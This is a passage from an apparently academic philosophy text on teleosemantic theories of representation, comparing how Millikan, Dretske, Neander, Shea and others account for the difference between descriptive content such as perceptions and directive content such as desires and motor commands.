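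Pain also has many causes. A foot may hurt because of a cut, a burn, a sprain or overuse, and in each case the person should protect it. This seems to support imperativism, but mutual information alone does not capture the difference between the many causes and the single response. Suppose a foot has eight equally likely conditions, four of which always cause pain and protective behaviour, while the other four cause neither. Pain reduces the uncertainty about the foot from 3 bits to 2, so it carries 1 bit about the foot. It also carries 1 bit about whether the person will protect the foot. To get the imperativist's result, we have to compare proportions, since pain removes only a third of the uncertainty about the foot but all of the uncertainty about the behaviour.

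Even this comparison depends on how we group the possibilities. If we count only two conditions of the foot, harmful and harmless, pain removes all the uncertainty about both the foot and the behaviour. This grouping would suit Peter Carruthers, who holds that unpleasant states represent their objects as bad for the organism. How we group behaviours matters too. Someone with a sore back may lie down, stretch or call a doctor, and pain carries much less information about which of these they will do than about whether they will do something protective. In *Pain experiences and their link to action*, Coninx (2020) examines which types of action the command could concern and argues that imperativists can't find a content that meets their own criteria of necessity and sufficiency.

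Teleosemantics offers a way to choose the groupings, since the relevant conditions and effects are those that explain why the pain system survived. Klein and Martínez think that imperativism fits well with teleosemantics, and suggest parts of the motor cortex as likely consumers of pain. But protecting a foot presumably helped our ancestors partly because the foot needed protection. By Millikan's definitions, pain would then both describe the foot and direct behaviour, even if it carried more information about behaviour.

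### Information without function

Measures of information cannot by themselves identify an error. In the last row of the table, the sender gives the leopard call for eagles and the eagle call for leopards nine times out of ten, and the receiver nearly always does the wrong thing. But the call carries exactly as much information as in the top row, because mutual information depends only on how strongly calls and predators are correlated, not on which call is paired with which predator.

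The standard for a "right" call comes from the payoffs. In evolutionary models, payoffs represent reproductive success, so a call that persists because of them has a selected function in Millikan's sense. Payoffs can therefore serve as the basis for function in these models, but the information measure leaves them out. This also makes the measure too sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a troop of vervets became more cautious and gave more false eagle calls, but still responded to every call. The calls would carry less information about eagles and so count as more directive, although on Millikan's account only the number of false calls would have changed.

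Desires are a further difficulty. Knowing that a woman wants to keep dry tells us little about what she will do unless we also know what she believes. If we instead measure information about the desired outcome, a desire that is rarely satisfied may carry hardly any, although its function can still be to bring that outcome about. Conversely, the firing of a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract carries a great deal of information about behaviour, but Ward denies that it is a representation.

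## Accounts that start from how representations are produced

Informational teleosemantics combines the ideas that representations carry information and that they have selected functions. It holds that a state represents whatever its producing system has the function of indicating or responding to. How other systems use the state matters much less than it does in Millikan's or Papineau's accounts.

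### Indicating and responding

Fred Dretske developed this approach in the 1980s. In his strict sense, a state indicates food only if, under suitable background conditions, it never occurs without food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that no state can indicate something that isn't so. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, since a state can fail to perform its function. Chediak (2014), in *Representação e contexto*, points out that Dretske later accepted indicators that are reliable only in an animal's natural habitat. In his example, flies choose a sugar that doesn't nourish them over a nutritious alternative, and starve. Presumably the taste they rely on is a good enough guide to food in their natural habitat.

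Dretske also discussed bacteria whose internal magnets pull them towards oxygen-free water. A bar magnet held nearby can lure them up to their deaths. The pull then misrepresents their surroundings if its function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if its function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske thought that selection left both descriptions of the function open, because the pull indicates the water *by* indicating the field. He suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. This would mean that innate perceptions have no content, and he later seems to have dropped the condition as a general requirement.

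Neander (2017), in *A Mark of the Mental*, develops a theory of this type for sensory and perceptual representations. One objection is that selected functions are effects, but a state's being a response to something is not an effect of the state. Neander replies that a *system* can have the function of responding to one thing by doing another. For example, many animals benefit more from producing melatonin, a hormone that makes them sleepy, in response to fading light than they would from producing it at random.

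Under the theory's main clause, a perceptual state represents C if the system that produces it has the function of producing it in response to C. Another clause deals with cases like Dretske's. Our visual system responds to a cow by responding to the light the cow reflects, not the other way around, so the resulting state represents the cow and not the light.

Martínez points out in a review of *A Mark of the Mental* that Millikan also accepts functions of this kind. Millikan's first example was the mechanism that changes a chameleon's colour to match what it is sitting on. Millikan and Neander therefore agree about which functions exist but disagree about which determine content.

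### What the frog's signal represents

For Millikan, the signal that makes a frog shoot out its tongue represents food, since only food benefits the frog. On Neander's theory, it represents something small, dark and moving.

Millikan and Neander can agree that frogs benefited from snapping at small, dark, moving things because these were often nutritious. But selection could favour the visual system only for sensitivities it had, and it is sensitive to size, darkness and movement, not to nutritional value. So if a frog snaps at a small dark pellet rolling past, its signal is false on Millikan's theory but true on Neander's. Error is still possible on Neander's theory. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs, and its signal then misrepresents them as small, dark, moving things.

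Research on toads gives Neander a further argument. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, describes T5.2 cells, which are brain cells that fire when a toad sees something with a worm-like configuration. They are selective because of the balance between the cells that excite them and the cells that inhibit them. They also fire at a red earthworm that toads find distasteful. Saying that the cells represent worm-like things helps explain how the toad's visual system works, but saying that they represent prey doesn't explain why they fire at the distasteful worm.

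However, the content *worm-like thing* doesn't explain why it is appropriate for the toad to try to eat what it sees. Collier therefore proposes that the cells represent both worm-like things and prey, because they have the function of varying with the presence of both. The first content explains how the toad's vision works, and the second explains its behaviour. If this is right, the dispute about the frog is partly about what we want content to explain. But both proposed contents are descriptive, not instructions to snap.

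### States whose objects are absent

A perception is usually caused by the presence of the thing it represents, whereas a desire usually arises when its object is missing. A monkey becomes thirsty when its body is short of water, so if thirst represented what its producer responds to, it would represent a shortage of water. Thirst may describe this shortage, but the monkey wants water.

A desire does not always represent the opposite of what its producer responds to, though this seems to hold for thirst. A woman who is about to go out in the rain may want to keep dry. She is still dry, so she forms the desire in response to the rain, not to being wet. The opposite of rain is dry weather, but she could satisfy her desire by standing under an umbrella in a downpour.

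Tim Schroeder raised this difficulty for Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod, who had adopted an informational account of visual perception. An intention to grasp a cookie has the function of causing the person to grasp it, not of keeping track of whether she is grasping it. In *Reply to Our Critics*, Jacob and Jeannerod (2007) agree that the problem arises but reply that it faces all teleosemantic accounts of belief-like representations, not just theirs. This reply seems too quick, because Millikan and Papineau define directive states separately, starting from what those states are supposed to bring about. The difficulty is much more serious for an account that starts from what a state's producer responds to.

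Neander avoids it by limiting what the theory covers. According to Martínez, the book does not try to explain the contents of thoughts, beliefs and desires. The definition covers only states of sensory and perceptual systems, so it assigns no content to motor instructions either. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, Neander described a "modest" kind of theory that would apply directly to perceptual representations, motor representations and innate concepts. Extending the theory to motor instructions would therefore be a natural next step, but the definition would need a separate clause for them.

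The theory suggests a different approach to human desires. Mendelovici and Bourget (2019), in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, report that Neander's book starts by assuming that most content ultimately derives from perceptual representations and perhaps a few core concepts. Someone who has acquired the concept of an umbrella by seeing umbrellas can use it in a desire when no umbrella is around. This would explain what the desire is about, but not what makes it a desire, because the belief that one has an umbrella uses the same concept. Nor would it help with thirst or simple motor instructions, which don't seem to depend on concepts.

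### Reversing the account

The most obvious repair is to reverse the account for directive states. A descriptive state would represent what its producer has the function of responding to, and a directive state would represent what it has the function of causing. The intention to grasp a cookie would then represent grasping the cookie, as it should. Papineau defines the contents of desires in essentially this way.

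Ward's examples of the heart and the spinal nerve cell show that having the function of causing something is not enough to make a state a representation. The descriptive side has a similar problem. Ward reports that, as William Ramsey observed, the immune system reliably responds to infections without having the job of representing them. Neander's definition doesn't have to exclude the immune system because it applies only to states that already count as perceptual representations. A reversed definition could likewise apply only to motor representations.

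Deciding where to stop along the causal chain is a less symmetrical problem. An instruction to grasp a cookie makes muscles contract, which closes the hand, which leads to eating and perhaps eventually to having children. The clause about the cow picks out the most distant thing that the visual system has the function of responding to. This works because causes further back soon stop mattering to selection. Frogs benefited from responding to flies, but not to the eggs that the flies hatched from. With effects, the benefit comes at the far end of the chain. If we reversed the clause about the cow too, every motor instruction would be an instruction to reproduce. The reversed account therefore needs another way to stop the chain, such as one of Papineau's tests for the specific function of a desire.

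A theory based on mutual information wouldn't need reversing, because mutual information is the same whichever of two things comes first. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, argues that parts of neuroscience implicitly treat a representation's content as the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information, once functions have narrowed down the candidates. If this account were extended from perceptions to instructions, it couldn't distinguish describing from directing, because the measure doesn't depend on order. It would also tend to pick out the wrong effects. Martínez cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that in a simple causal chain from bug to light to brain cell, the cell carries at least as much information about the light as about the bug. By the same theorem, an instruction would carry at least as much information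 about the muscle contraction as about the grasp.

### Does the consumer come back?

The reversed account may also bring back Millikan's consumer under another name. A brain state causes a grasp only because certain nerves and muscles respond to it in the right way. If a surgeon connected the same pathway to the foot, the same state might cause a kick. Millikan would call these nerves and muscles consumers because they carry out the instruction.

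The two accounts still differ, because Millikan requires the consumer to have the function of responding to the state, whereas the reversed account requires only that the *state* has the function of causing the effect. For example, a parasite inside an ant might release a chemical that makes the ant climb a blade of grass, where a sheep will eat the ant and become the parasite's new host. The chemical has the function of making the ant climb, but nothing in the ant has the function of responding to the chemical.

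On the reversed account, this chemical could count as an instruction to climb. It seems more like one of Ward's triggers, since it exploits the ant's nervous system without any arrangement between the two for passing on instructions. We could exclude it by requiring that something in the ant have the function of responding to it, but that thing would be a consumer. We could instead limit the definition to motor representations, but we would then be assuming in advance which states represent.

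### Desire and reward

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske ties the objects of desires to the results that reinforce behaviour. Suppose a rat presses a lever while a light is on and gets food. The food rewards the rat, so its inner indicator of the light comes to control its pressing. But food rewards the rat only when it is hungry. For Dretske, hunger is a desire for food because it is the state that makes food rewarding. This definition doesn't depend on what causes hunger, so hunger can be a desire for food even if no food is present when it begins.

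Papineau's and Devitt's objections to accounts based on reward apply here, as does a version of Dretske's own problem about the bacteria. Rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories. We might reasonably conclude that they want sweetness and not nourishment. But a sweet taste strengthens behaviour by causing activity in the rat's brain. If a desire is for whatever strengthens behaviour, we need a reason to say that the rat wants sweetness and not just this brain activity.

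An account of direction of fit also needs a standard that the world can fail to meet. From the fact that food would reward a hungry rat, we can infer what the rat is disposed to learn, but not that it is supposed to get food. Dretske could add that selection favoured hunger because it led animals to get food. Hunger would then have the function of getting the animal food, and this function would explain hunger's direction of fit, as on the reversed account.

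### Two clauses for two kinds of content

Another option is to let producers determine descriptive content and consumers determine directive content. The hybrid theories that Martínez (2010) describes and favours in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology* instead use both producers and consumers to determine a *single* content. Martínez combines the two because starting only from useful properties makes contents too specific, and starting only from detectable properties makes them too close to the sense organs. On the first approach, an animal looking for a mate would represent something like a fertile mate that will not die before reproducing.

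A theory with separate clauses for descriptive and directive content would let an informational theorist keep Neander's account of perception while accepting that directive states need consumers. Having several clauses is not in itself an objection to a theory. Mendelovici and Bourget explain that Neander's theory already has one clause for systems whose states mirror relations among external things and another for states that the first clause doesn't cover.

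However, the two clauses may assign contents that don't fit together. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. The kimu enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or red flowers. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Neander's theory, the brain state represents red. But if a desire is for the result that explains why selection favoured it, the kimu want to avoid snorf. They would see something red, want to avoid snorf, and climb towards the red thing without any belief connecting red things with avoiding snorf.

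Pietroski points out that the kimu would happily approach a red flag in a crowd of snorf, so it is more natural to say that they want to see red. A mixed theory can accommodate this if it uses Papineau's idea that a desire is for the result we pursue whether or not we think it will lead to anything else. Seeing red is such a result for the kimu, and avoiding snorf is not. But the theory's clause for desires then can't determine their contents solely from the benefits that selection favoured.

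Even if the clauses assign the right contents, it is not obvious why both are about *representation*. Each appeals to a function and a causal connection, but melatonin involves these too. The body has the function of producing melatonin in response to fading light, and melatonin has the function of causing sleepiness. If we applied the clauses without restricting them to representations, melatonin would count as describing the light as fading and directing the body to become sleepy. Millikan can accept something like this, because she counts chemical messengers as limiting cases of representation. But someone who thinks melatonin represents nothing needs to add a requirement.

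Ward suggests that both kinds of representation help a system achieve constancy despite variation. We can see an object as the same size while it moves closer and its image on the retina grows, so this perception is decoupled from any particular stimulation of the eye. Similarly, a state in the premotor cortex can produce a grasp with different fingers or from different starting positions, so it is decoupled from any particular movement. Melatonin doesn't seem to have this flexibility.

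This gives perceptions and motor instructions something in common, but it concerns what makes them representations, not what determines their contents. The mixed theory would still have to explain why a perception's content is its cause while a motor instruction's content is its effect. Millikan's theory has less to explain because it derives both kinds of content from a single explanation of how producers and consumers succeeded together.

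## Shea's account based on what explains success

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, also derives descriptive and directive content from a single explanation of success, but without Millikan's consumers. A bee dance has an obvious consumer, but a state in the brain may feed several systems at once and receive signals back from them, which makes it hard to identify one as *the* consumer. Shea therefore asks how all the parts of a system together enable it to succeed. He develops the account for unconscious processes such as vision and the control of movement, and sets beliefs and desires aside.

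### Task functions

A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that has stabilised through natural selection, learning or its contribution to the organism's survival. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different external conditions. For example, if an experimenter secretly moves a target while a person's eyes are jumping towards it, the person's reaching hand still goes to the new position. People wearing goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees miss by nearly that much at first, but hit the target again after a series of attempts.

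Millikan's selected functions don't have to be robust. Shea adds this requirement because he thinks representations are most useful for explaining how a system gets the same result in varying circumstances. A ball that constantly shook itself would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but this would not be a robust outcome in his sense, because the ball doesn't respond to any input.

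Task functions can also arise within a single lifetime. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain acquires a new task function, even though the habit does nothing for its survival or its offspring. Swampman would have no task functions when he first formed, but he would begin to acquire them as soon as his actions helped keep him alive or he learned from them.

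### Correlations that explain success

Shea illustrates the rest of the account with a simple machine that moves along a line. One internal state, *r*, varies with the machine's position. Another, *t*, changes at random until the machine happens to stop at a power source and recharge, which fixes *t* at the value for that place. From then on the machine's speed and direction depend on the difference

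δ = *t* − *r*.

Suppose the power source is at 10. If the machine is at 4, δ is 6 and the machine moves forward. If someone then pushes it to 12, δ is −2 and the machine moves back. It stops when δ is zero. Reaching the power source is now a task function, because the machine gets there from many starting points and recharging gave it this disposition.

If a lamp stands at one end of the line, *r* will correlate with brightness as well as with position. Position explains the machine's success on its own, but brightness explains it only given that brightness varies with position. Shea calls an explanation "unmediated" if it doesn't depend on a further correlation like this, and he holds that a state represents the condition that figures in the unmediated explanation. So *r* represents the machine's position. A rough check is to ask which correlation would most improve the machine's performance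 if it were stronger. Here, strengthening the correlation with position would help more than strengthening the one with brightness.

### Producing a condition and relying on it

Shea defines the two kinds of content as follows, where C is some condition:

- A state directs *produce C* if its producing C is part of the unmediated explanation of how the system performs its task functions.
- A state describes C as obtaining if C's obtaining when the state occurs is part of such an explanation, by a route that does not run through the state's producing C.

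The last clause keeps directive states from automatically counting as descriptive. Suppose an animal has a state whose role is to get it to obtain sugar. When this state occurs, the animal usually obtains some, and obtaining sugar helps explain why the mechanism has persisted. Without the clause, the state would also describe the animal as obtaining sugar. But obtaining sugar helps explain the mechanism's persistence only because the state led the animal to obtain it, so the clause makes the state purely directive.

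The state could still gain descriptive content if it acquired a second role. For example, if the animal's body also used the state as a signal to release insulin in advance, the insulin would be useful only if sugar was on its way.

### Raising an arm

Shea's main example of such a double role is the motor command that makes a person hold out her right arm. The raised arm would pull her off balance, so other parts of the motor system respond to the command by tensing muscles in her legs and pelvis before sensory feedback could show that the arm has gone up. The command directs the arm to go up, since raising the arm is what it contributes. It also describes the arm as about to be up, because the balancing movements keep her upright only if the arm goes up; otherwise they would tip her the other way.

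The command does cause the arm to rise, so the clause about producing C might seem to rule out this descriptive content. Shea replies that the balancing movements would work just as well if the command had no part in raising the arm and merely detected some other sign that it was about to rise. If the same state occurred in the woman's brain just before a physiotherapist lifted her arm, the balancing movements would still keep her upright, because they rely on the arm being up, however it got there.

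This gives the command the structure that Millikan attributes to intentions, in which a single event is both the satisfaction condition and the truth condition. Unlike the two conditions of a bee dance, these can't fail separately. If someone has strapped the woman's arm to her side, the command is both unsatisfied and false. But its two contents explain different failures. She doesn't point at what she wanted to because the directive was unsatisfied, and she wobbles because the description was false.

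It can be hard to tell a second description from a second directive. The worm *C. elegans* has a reflex that steadies it when it feels pressure at its front end. The reflex would interfere when the worm pushes itself forward, so the command to move forward also cancels it. Shea notes that we could read the command's signal to the steadying mechanism as a description that the worm is moving forward, or as a directive to stay inactive. By his definitions both readings seem right, because the command helps by producing the inactivity, and the inactivity helps because the worm is moving. The arm command would then also direct the legs to tense, unless some other state does so.

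### Correcting a movement in advance

A predictive comparator corrects a movement before feedback from the senses arrives. A copy of the motor command goes to a part of the brain that predicts what the command will do. The brain then compares this prediction with the intended result and adjusts the command. For example, if a woman is reaching for a cup and the prediction puts her hand 2 centimetres to the left of it, the command changes while her hand is still moving.

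Shea holds that the prediction is descriptive and the command purely directive, because the description appears only after a further processing step. This reason seems incomplete, because a further step doesn't generally prevent the earlier state from being descriptive. In Shea's account of vision, for example, states that track the colours of surfaces describe those colours, even though later steps combine them with other information to compute how an object is moving.

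The clause about producing C provides a better reason. If the command predicted the movement without causing it, adjusting the command would not correct the reach. The comparator's success therefore depends on the command producing the movement, whereas the success of the balancing movements does not.

### Number, choice and place

People and some other animals have a rough sense of number that works for objects, flashes and tones. Suppose an experimenter rewards people for pressing a button once for each object they see, and for moving a slider to show how many tones they hear. When there are seven items, the same brain state leads to seven presses or to a movement of the slider, depending on another state that registers whether the items are objects or tones. Shea counts the number state as purely descriptive. As with the belief about the umbrella, its uses share a condition (that there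 are seven items) but not a result.

Shea also finds separate descriptive and directive states in an experiment by Mante and colleagues, in which monkeys watched moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether they would earn juice for judging the main colour or the main direction of motion, and they answered by moving their eyes to one side. The states that register the cue, the colour and the motion are descriptive, and the state that drives the eye movement is directive. The directive state also correlates with a more complicated condition, that most of the dots are red *or* most are moving left. Shea denies that it describes this condition. Other states track colour, motion and the current task more closely, so treating the directive state as a description too would add nothing to the explanation.

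A simpler condition, that looking left will earn juice, is harder to rule out. The state that sends the monkey's eyes to the left usually occurs when this condition holds. The condition helps to explain why the monkey gets juice, and the state doesn't bring it about. By Shea's definition, the state may therefore describe looking left as rewarding, just as a desire may describe its object as beneficial by Millikan's definitions. Shea accepts a similar result for a simulated network that learns to sort objects, whose output both directs the system to put an object in box A and describes the object as belonging to category A. He therefore needs a reason to treat the monkey's state differently.

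Place cells are brain cells that fire when a rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate each other, and before a rat sets off they fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes. Evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan, and Shea assumes that a rat picks the shortest one that leads to food. The connection between two cells describes their locations as close together, because the rat relies on the locations being close and does nothing to make them close.

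A single cell can have different contents at different times. While the rat explores, a cell's firing describes the rat as being at a certain place. Shea supposes, for illustration, that the rat follows its chosen route by activating the cell for the next place as a target and moving to reduce the difference between that cell's activity and the activity of the cell for its present location. The target cell's firing then directs the rat to go to that place. During planning, a cell's firing neither describes nor directs, and may instead have a content like *suppose you were there*.

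Like Millikan, Shea counts direction of fit as part of a state's content. But the place cell example shows how a system could reuse one state so that a description and a directive are about the same place. Practical reasoning seems to require this kind of sharing, which Millikan's 1995 paper does not explain.

### Stricter tests for directive states

Some philosophers set a higher standard for directive content. Carolyn Price requires that the system be able to bring about the outcome through a range of behaviours. Shea objects that many motor commands would then have no content, although they are important in explaining how animals act. Imogen Dickie requires that the behaviour stop once the system detects that it has achieved the outcome. Shea considers this too demanding as a general requirement, because the system would need a separate description of the outcome to compare with its goal.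 Millikan used a similar test in 2004, but only to distinguish pure directives from pushmi-pullyu representations.

He treats such abilities as additions to a simpler system. An animal could have separate descriptive and directive states without being able to detect when it has reached a goal. Even if it could detect this, it might be unable to use one state in both roles. Human desires also vary in strength, which helps people decide which to act on when they conflict.

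Learning can apparently turn a description into a directive. A rat that has often seen a light come on with food will learn to do things that switch on the light, even if no food follows while it is learning. Shea takes this as strong evidence that a state that described the light has come to direct the rat to turn it on.

Shea's definitions usually give the same results as tests of whether a state is tied more closely to the world or to behaviour, but those tests miss the descriptive content of the arm command. He also thinks his account avoids Artiga's argument, because a long list of alternative effects is unlikely to explain why a system reliably achieves any one of them.

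### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a state changes the condition that it tracks. The state δ in the machine corresponds to the distance from the power source and also reduces it. If the machine covers half the remaining distance at each step, δ goes from 6 to 3 to 1.5. Earlier values of δ helped cause the present distance, but the present value did not. At each step, δ can therefore describe the present distance and direct a movement that will change it. The definitions separate these roles as long as we distinguish the distance before each movement from the distance after it.

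When the woman's brain predicts that her hand will land to the left of the cup, the prediction must describe where her hand would land if the command stayed the same. The resulting correction prevents her hand from landing there, so if the prediction described where her hand will actually land, it would be false whenever the correction worked.

A harder case comes from predictive coding, a theory on which the brain constantly works to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and sensory input. According to *Perception vs action*, perception does this by adjusting predictive states to fit the world, whereas in action the corresponding states stay fixed and the agent adjusts the world to fit them. But a system might do both at once. Suppose a state represents a hand as being 10 centimetres along a table when it is really at 6. The hand moves to 9, and the brain revises the state to 9. The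 resulting match is due partly to the movement and partly to the revision. Shea's definitions allow the state to have both directive and descriptive content, but they require a route to success that doesn't depend on the state producing the condition. Here there is only one route, and producing and revising both contribute to it. It might be more accurate to say that the state is directive and descriptive to different degrees, as with the measures of information in signalling games.

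### Do explanations depend on interests?

In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) objects that the word "unmediated" makes content depend on which explanations theorists find simple. The frog's signal correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious flying objects, and all three correlations are objective. Egan argues that the third gives a more direct explanation only because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients.

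In *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies*, Shea answers that the causes of success determine what is represented, whatever anybody wants to explain. Swallowing a fly helps a frog to survive, but the fly's being black does not. Similarly, an object tips the scales because of its mass, even though objects with more volume may usually have more mass. This seems a good reason to deny that the frog represents small dark things. Shea admits that it may still be unclear whether the relevant cause is that the object is a fly or that it is a nutritious flying object.

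This remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the direction of fit of the frog's signal. The signal produces neither flies nor food nor dark specks, so it is descriptive whichever of them it represents. The uncertainty matters more for the arm command. If staying upright is a task of its own, the balancing movements rely on the arm's being up. But if the task is to raise an arm without falling over, every explanation of success includes the command's raising the arm, and the command's descriptive content seems to disappear. Shea could appeal to history to argue that staying upright is a separate task. People also have to keep their balance on slopes, under loads and when bumped, so evolution and learning have stabilised staying upright for reasons unrelated to raising an arm.

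In *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, Rupert (2021) doubts that cognitive science mainly explains success and failure. After seeing the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it, people are more likely to write "lamp" in a list of furniture. Psychologists would use representations to explain this, although writing "lamp" is neither a success nor a failure. Shea concedes that much of cognitive science probably doesn't explicitly aim to explain success and failure, but insists that explaining behaviour is one of its central concerns.

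He could add that a state may keep a content it acquired through success elsewhere. In another of Rupert's examples, someone throws a broken can-opener across the room in frustration. The throw achieves nothing, but the commands that move the arm could have become directive through years of successful reaching and throwing. Rupert anticipates this reply and points out that, for Shea, two states belong to the same type only if the system processes them in the same way. This requirement is a serious problem for concepts, which people use very differently in different situations, but less so for arm commands, which move the arm in much the same way whether or not the throw has any point.

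## Desires with no history of selection

A motor command can acquire a function through years of reaching, but many human desires have no such history. Millikan's example is a desire to climb Mount Everest backward. Presumably no ancestor had this desire, and the person who has it may never have had it before. If a desire's satisfaction condition is a result it has the function of producing, and functions come from past effects, this desire seems to have no satisfaction condition.

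Beliefs raise the same problem, since our distant ancestors had no thoughts about microwave ovens or democracy. Some teleosemanticists answer that a new state can get its function from the mechanism that produces it. Others answer that learning is a form of selection, which can create functions within a single lifetime.

### How a new colour can have a function

Suppose that a chameleon climbs onto a flowerpot in a shade of yellow that no chameleon has ever sat on, and its skin turns the same yellow. Selection can't have favoured this colour, because no chameleon has had it before. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains how Millikan can still give it a function, assuming for the sake of the example that chameleons change colour in order to hide:

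1. The mechanism that changes the skin has a *relational* function, which is to produce a colour that matches whatever the chameleon is sitting on. Selection favoured the mechanism because matching colours hid earlier chameleons from predators.
2. This chameleon is sitting on a yellow flowerpot, so the mechanism is now supposed to turn its skin yellow.
3. The mechanism is supposed to hide the chameleon *by* changing its colour. The yellow is one stage in this process, so it has the function of helping to bring about the later stages, which here means hiding the chameleon against the flowerpot.

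The function in the last step is a derived function. A new state gets only those of its producer's functions that come later in the same process. For example, if the skin also keeps out water, it doesn't follow that the yellow colour has that function.

Some critics see derived functions as an ad hoc addition to the theory. Roloff replies that they only redescribe relational functions. To say that the chameleon's yellow color is supposed to hide it against the flowerpot is just to say that its color-changing mechanism is supposed to hide it by matching its background, and that its background is a yellow flowerpot. This reply seems right, and it also shows that a derived function can be only as specific as the relation and the circumstances make it.

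### From colours to desires

Millikan treats a new desire in the same way, as a stage in the process that is supposed to form beneficial desires and fulfil them. But the chameleon's surroundings determine which colour its skin should be, whereas what a person wants usually doesn't exist yet. The relation to a benefit doesn't settle what the desire is for either, because almost anything a person might want could be beneficial. Shea points out that some derived functions are much more specific than others. Infants have a mechanism for learning to recognise people by their faces, and when an infant meets somebody new, the resulting state has the function of tracking that particular person. Classical conditioning gives a newly learned association only the very general function of tracking something useful. A mechanism for forming beneficial desires seems more like classical conditioning. By itself,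 it would give the desire to climb Everest backward the function of benefiting the climber, which isn't enough to make it a desire to climb.

Concepts can supply the missing detail. Roloff suggests that we have mechanisms with the relational function of producing a concept of whatever we have just experienced. When someone first hears about democracy, the concept they form has the derived function of collecting and storing information about democracy. The would-be climber has acquired concepts of Everest, climbing and moving backward, and has used each in many other thoughts. If her decision-making system has the function of bringing about whatever the concepts in a desire jointly describe, this rule covers her new desire, just as the bees' rule covers a dance at an angle no bee has danced before. Like Millikan's account of the umbrella belief, this answer needs a full theory of concepts,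 but Roloff only sketches one.

The rule also helps with desires that are bad for reproduction, such as a woman's desire never to have children. A mechanism that is supposed to form biologically beneficial desires has presumably malfunctioned if it forms this one. Roloff points out that a state can have derived functions even if its producer made it somewhat abnormally, much as a malformed heart is still supposed to pump blood. But if the only derived function of the woman's desire were to benefit her biologically, it would be a desire for the opposite of what she wants.

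The example of the bee with a damaged sense of gravity, which dances at 60 degrees when the clover is at 40, shows how to avoid this result. The mechanism that produced the dance is supposed to send other bees to the clover, so the dance has the derived function of sending them to 40 degrees. But dances are also supposed to send bees in the direction that matches the dance's angle, so this one is supposed to send them to 60 degrees. These functions conflict, and the dance's satisfaction condition comes from its angle of 60 degrees. Similarly, the satisfaction condition of the woman's desire comes from the concepts that make it up. Biological benefit helps explain why people have a system for fulfilling desires, but it doesn't determine what each desire is for.

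### Learning as selection

In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau (2019) argue that learning can create functions in its own right. They imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One brain cell responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third cell that makes the rat eat. The rat gets food when it tries a red thing and nothing when it tries a blue one, so its brain keeps the connection from the "red" cell and eliminates the connection from the "blue" one.

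One of the two rival connections persists because it led to successful feeding, so Garson and Papineau conclude that it now has the function of causing feeding. On theories that emphasise the consumer, the connection's activity represents that something edible is present, although Neander would say that it represents something red. The same reasoning applies to longer pathways and to groups of connections.

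Kingsbury objects that selection requires copying. The surviving connection has only lasted longer than its rival. Hard rocks on a beach also last longer than soft ones, but being hard is not their function. Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, holds that lasting longer can be enough if it happens within a population. Garson and Papineau add that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting. One rock's erosion makes no difference to the next rock, but connections between nerve cells compete. In newborn rats, for example, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, and within a few weeks only one connection remains.

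This is a good reason to distinguish brain connections from rocks. But the rat in the example has not acquired a new *desire*. It was already hungry and has learned to recognise something that satisfies hunger. Similarly, in Shea's example of a child who learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, the clapping acquires the function of making the parent smile, but the child presumably liked smiles beforehand. To create a new desire, learning would have to favour a state aimed at a new result over rivals aimed at other results.

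Addiction is closer to what we need. Normally, an unexpected reward causes certain brain cells to release dopamine, which strengthens the connections that led to the reward. Alcohol, nicotine and cocaine trigger a lot of dopamine whether or not they benefit the person, so they strengthen whatever connections led to taking them. Garson and Papineau call this a "rogue" selection process. They think the strengthened connections have the function of making the person seek the drug, even though the learning system didn't evolve to produce such behaviour.

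Roloff replies that these connections have derived functions too. Dopamine strengthened them in the usual way, and only the cause of its release was unusual. This shows that they have *some* derived function, but it is less clear that the function is to obtain the drug. The learning system is supposed to produce behaviour that leads to real benefits, and drinking too much doesn't. If an addicted rat has no concept of alcohol to determine what it craves, treating learning as selection explains the content of its craving more directly.

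### How much history is enough?

In Garson and Papineau's example, one meal seems to be enough to preserve the rat's new connection. Shea also accepts that a single episode can sometimes create a function, but not if its good effect was a coincidence. Suppose a girl eats a mango for the first time, enjoys it and wants another. She enjoyed it because of its taste, which other mangoes share, so one mango may be enough to create a function. Now suppose she hears wonderful news while eating a dull biscuit, and afterwards starts wanting biscuits. The biscuit had nothing to do with the news, so on Shea's view this episode doesn't give her new desire a function. She still wants biscuits, though, and her concept of a biscuit explains this better than her history of rewards.

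Someone lying in the bath might think of climbing Everest backward, briefly want to do it, and never act on the desire. Reinforcement can't give this desire a function, because the desire has led to no result that could be rewarded and hasn't outlasted any rival. Learning as selection therefore can't be the whole answer to the problem of new desires. As Roloff emphasises, derived functions don't require the new state to have been selected itself, so derived functions and the combination of concepts can still explain what this person wanted.

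Selection may still explain where the concepts in these desires come from. Garson and Papineau describe Millikan's proposal that we test our concepts by whether they lead us to contradict ourselves. They imagine a man who has a single concept for candyfloss and fibreglass insulation. He eats some candyfloss and judges that the stuff is sweet, then later eats some fibreglass and judges that it is not. The contradiction leads him to abandon the concept or split it in two. Concepts would therefore go through a kind of selection even if particular desires did not.

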